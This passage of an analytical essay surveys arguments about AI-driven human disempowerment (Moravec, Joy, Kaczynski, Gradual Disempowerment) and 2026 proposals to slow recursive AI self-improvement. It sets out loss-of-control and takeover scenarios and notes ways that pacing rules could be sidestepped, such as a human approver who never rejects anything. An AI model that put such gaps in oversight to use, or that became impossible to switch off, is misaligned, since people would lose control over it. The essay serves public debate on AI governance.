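4. The companies use it to pay the next year's tax.

Each company needs customers, because it will fail if its rivals get all the sales. As a group, however, the companies only get back the money they paid in tax, and they give people $1 trillion worth of products every year. If they all stopped paying tax at once, they would lose their customers but be better off.

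Being customers therefore gives people no independent power over the companies. People can influence what the companies make only while governments can collect the tax that pays for pensions. Giving people shares instead would not change this, because a dividend is also a legal claim that somebody has to enforce. The arrangement depends on the laws built into the companies, and on whether anyone could use force against a company that had lost them.

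### Bill Joy's alarm

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was horrified by *Robot*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) quotes a passage in which Moravec compares people to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge formed to North America, slightly more efficient mammals arrived and wiped out almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, by driving up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live.

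In a year, a field might grow $2,000 worth of food, or hold solar panels that earn a robot company $20,000. The company can easily outbid the farmer for the land. If this happens to enough fields, people will go hungry even though nobody set out to harm them.

Moravec added that the market isn't completely free. Governments collect taxes, so they could support people "in high style" on the products of robot labour, perhaps for a long while. Joy called the passage a textbook dystopia. He took Moravec to mean that robots would eventually succeed us and that humans clearly face extinction.

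Another passage, by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, troubled Joy even more. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually society would be too complicated for people to run, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy considered Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people, criminally insane, but saw some merit in the argument. Today, by contrast, AI could not keep running without people.

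The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He may be right, but the changes people get used to could include losing control.

Joy worried most about self-replication because, he wrote, a bomb explodes only once but one robot can become many. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would not need large facilities or rare materials, so knowledge alone would be enough to cause a disaster. He may be right about an engineered virus, but a robot that copied itself would need chips, and governments can find and inspect chip factories.

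Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that Joy saw where the technology was heading but overlooked how society could slow it down or change its direction. They pointed out that experts in 1974 had predicted 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, about forty times the number that existed when Brown and Duguid wrote.

Genetically modified crops were their best example. In the late 1990s the industry seemed unstoppable. Within a few years, European campaigners had obstructed it with lawsuits and regulations, shoppers were avoiding its products, and farmers were uprooting crops they feared nobody would buy. StarLink, a type of modified maize, had earned its maker less than $1 million in licensing fees, but dealing with the contaminated crops was costing it hundreds of millions.

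These cases show that the public can stop something that large companies badly want. But the seed companies needed farmers to plant their crops and shoppers to buy the food, and people would have less power over companies that needed neither.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) has as its central argument that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI or dictator trying to take it. People influence these systems directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the systems can't run without them. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants has good reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if its leaders care only about power. If AI does all their work, the government loses that reason.

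Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens, and so have less need to give them a say. Moravec chose some of the same countries as models of a happy retirement. Both descriptions fit the Gulf states, whose citizens live comfortably but have little political power. Resource income doesn't have to lead to this, since Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. People can also be needed and still be treated badly, as enslaved workers were.

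People often use one institution to restrain another, for example by electing politicians who regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this may fail if people are losing influence over all their institutions at once. Companies that run on AI could spend their profits on lobbying, and AI-made news and entertainment could change what voters want.

A forum post, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, replies that people will lose their wages but not their property. If AIs own nothing, all income will go to the humans who own capital. If AIs do earn money, governments can tax more than half of it and give it to people. The post accepts that power might become concentrated in a very small group, but sees little reason why that group would lose it too, provided AI does what they want and tells them the truth. It guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-behaved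 AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

A president with an honest, superintelligent adviser would probably see a loss of human power coming, which is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would drift out of power by accident. This is much less reassuring for everyone else, because a small group that owned the machines would need the public even less than an oil state does, and the tax meant to support people would depend on that group's consent. AI that faithfully serves a company may also harm people if the company aims only to grow.

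The post also suggests dealing with the problem as it emerges, since a gradual change leaves time to react. That works only if people act while they still have some leverage. For example, a general strike is a powerful threat today, but it would achieve nothing in an economy where nobody had a job.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society heading for catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process down. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most powerful systems exist, because people respond to what they believe is coming. Resistance might not succeed, but a forecast that leaves it out is unreliable. By the time the paper appeared, some people building AI had already asked their government for a way to slow it down.

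### Proposals for slowing self-improvement

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). It later had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that automated research could push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and Moravec thought nobody could stop for the same reason. But the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

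The letter's request is sensible, because a treaty on AI research would do little good if no country could check whether the others were obeying it. The letter doesn't describe the tools, though, or call for a slowdown yet.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

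The speed limit is a waiting period before a new frontier model can help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

A wait like this has little effect while progress is slow. If each generation takes six months, a 14-day wait adds at most 8% to the cycle, and less if the previous model keeps working during the wait. The effect is much larger if AI progress becomes very fast. A lab that could produce a new generation every ten days would need 100 days per generation with a 90-day wait, or 24 days with Anthropic's 14-day wait. The wait limits the speed of the whole process, as the human share does in the bottleneck formula.

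The required wait would not keep people involved in making the models, though. AI could do all of the research before and after it, and people would only get time to examine each model. The rule also wouldn't limit how much better each generation could be. If it applied only to much stronger models, a company might avoid it by making many small improvements.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A company's motives are a good reason for somebody else to set the rules, though they don't show that its proposal is bad. Anthropic's own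 waiting period is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants the law to impose.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the plan is a step in the right direction but much too weak. Making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to agree to one. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

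Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes that AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Waits of two or three months could make a real difference if a year or two is enough to make AI safe, but they are far too short if safety needs many years, as Lifland thinks.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. Reason magazine objects, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), that it would make existing AI illegal. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban that would cover only recursive self-improvement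 was a priority for the next Congress.

The narrower ban would do the most to protect the jobs of human researchers, but its effect would depend on how the law defined what it banned, and AI companies disagree about that definition. If the law covered any AI that helps to build the next model, it would prohibit the way every leading lab now works. If it covered only fully autonomous research, a company could comply by having one person approve each step, even if that person never rejected anything.

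| Proposal | What it would prevent | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nothing directly, but it could make a joint slowdown possible | Everything, until governments used the tools |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | More than about four to six generations a year of much stronger models, each helping to build the next | Research without people, and large improvements in each generation |
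| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligent AI and its listed precursors in the United States | The same work in other countries |
| Casar's narrower ban | AI building better AI in the United States, depending on the definition | Better AI that people design |

These proposals deal mainly with the design of AI, but Moravec's robot companies would also need to take over production. If a chip factory replaced its last technician with a robot that only repaired pumps, it would not break Amodei's speed limit or a ban on recursive self-improvement.
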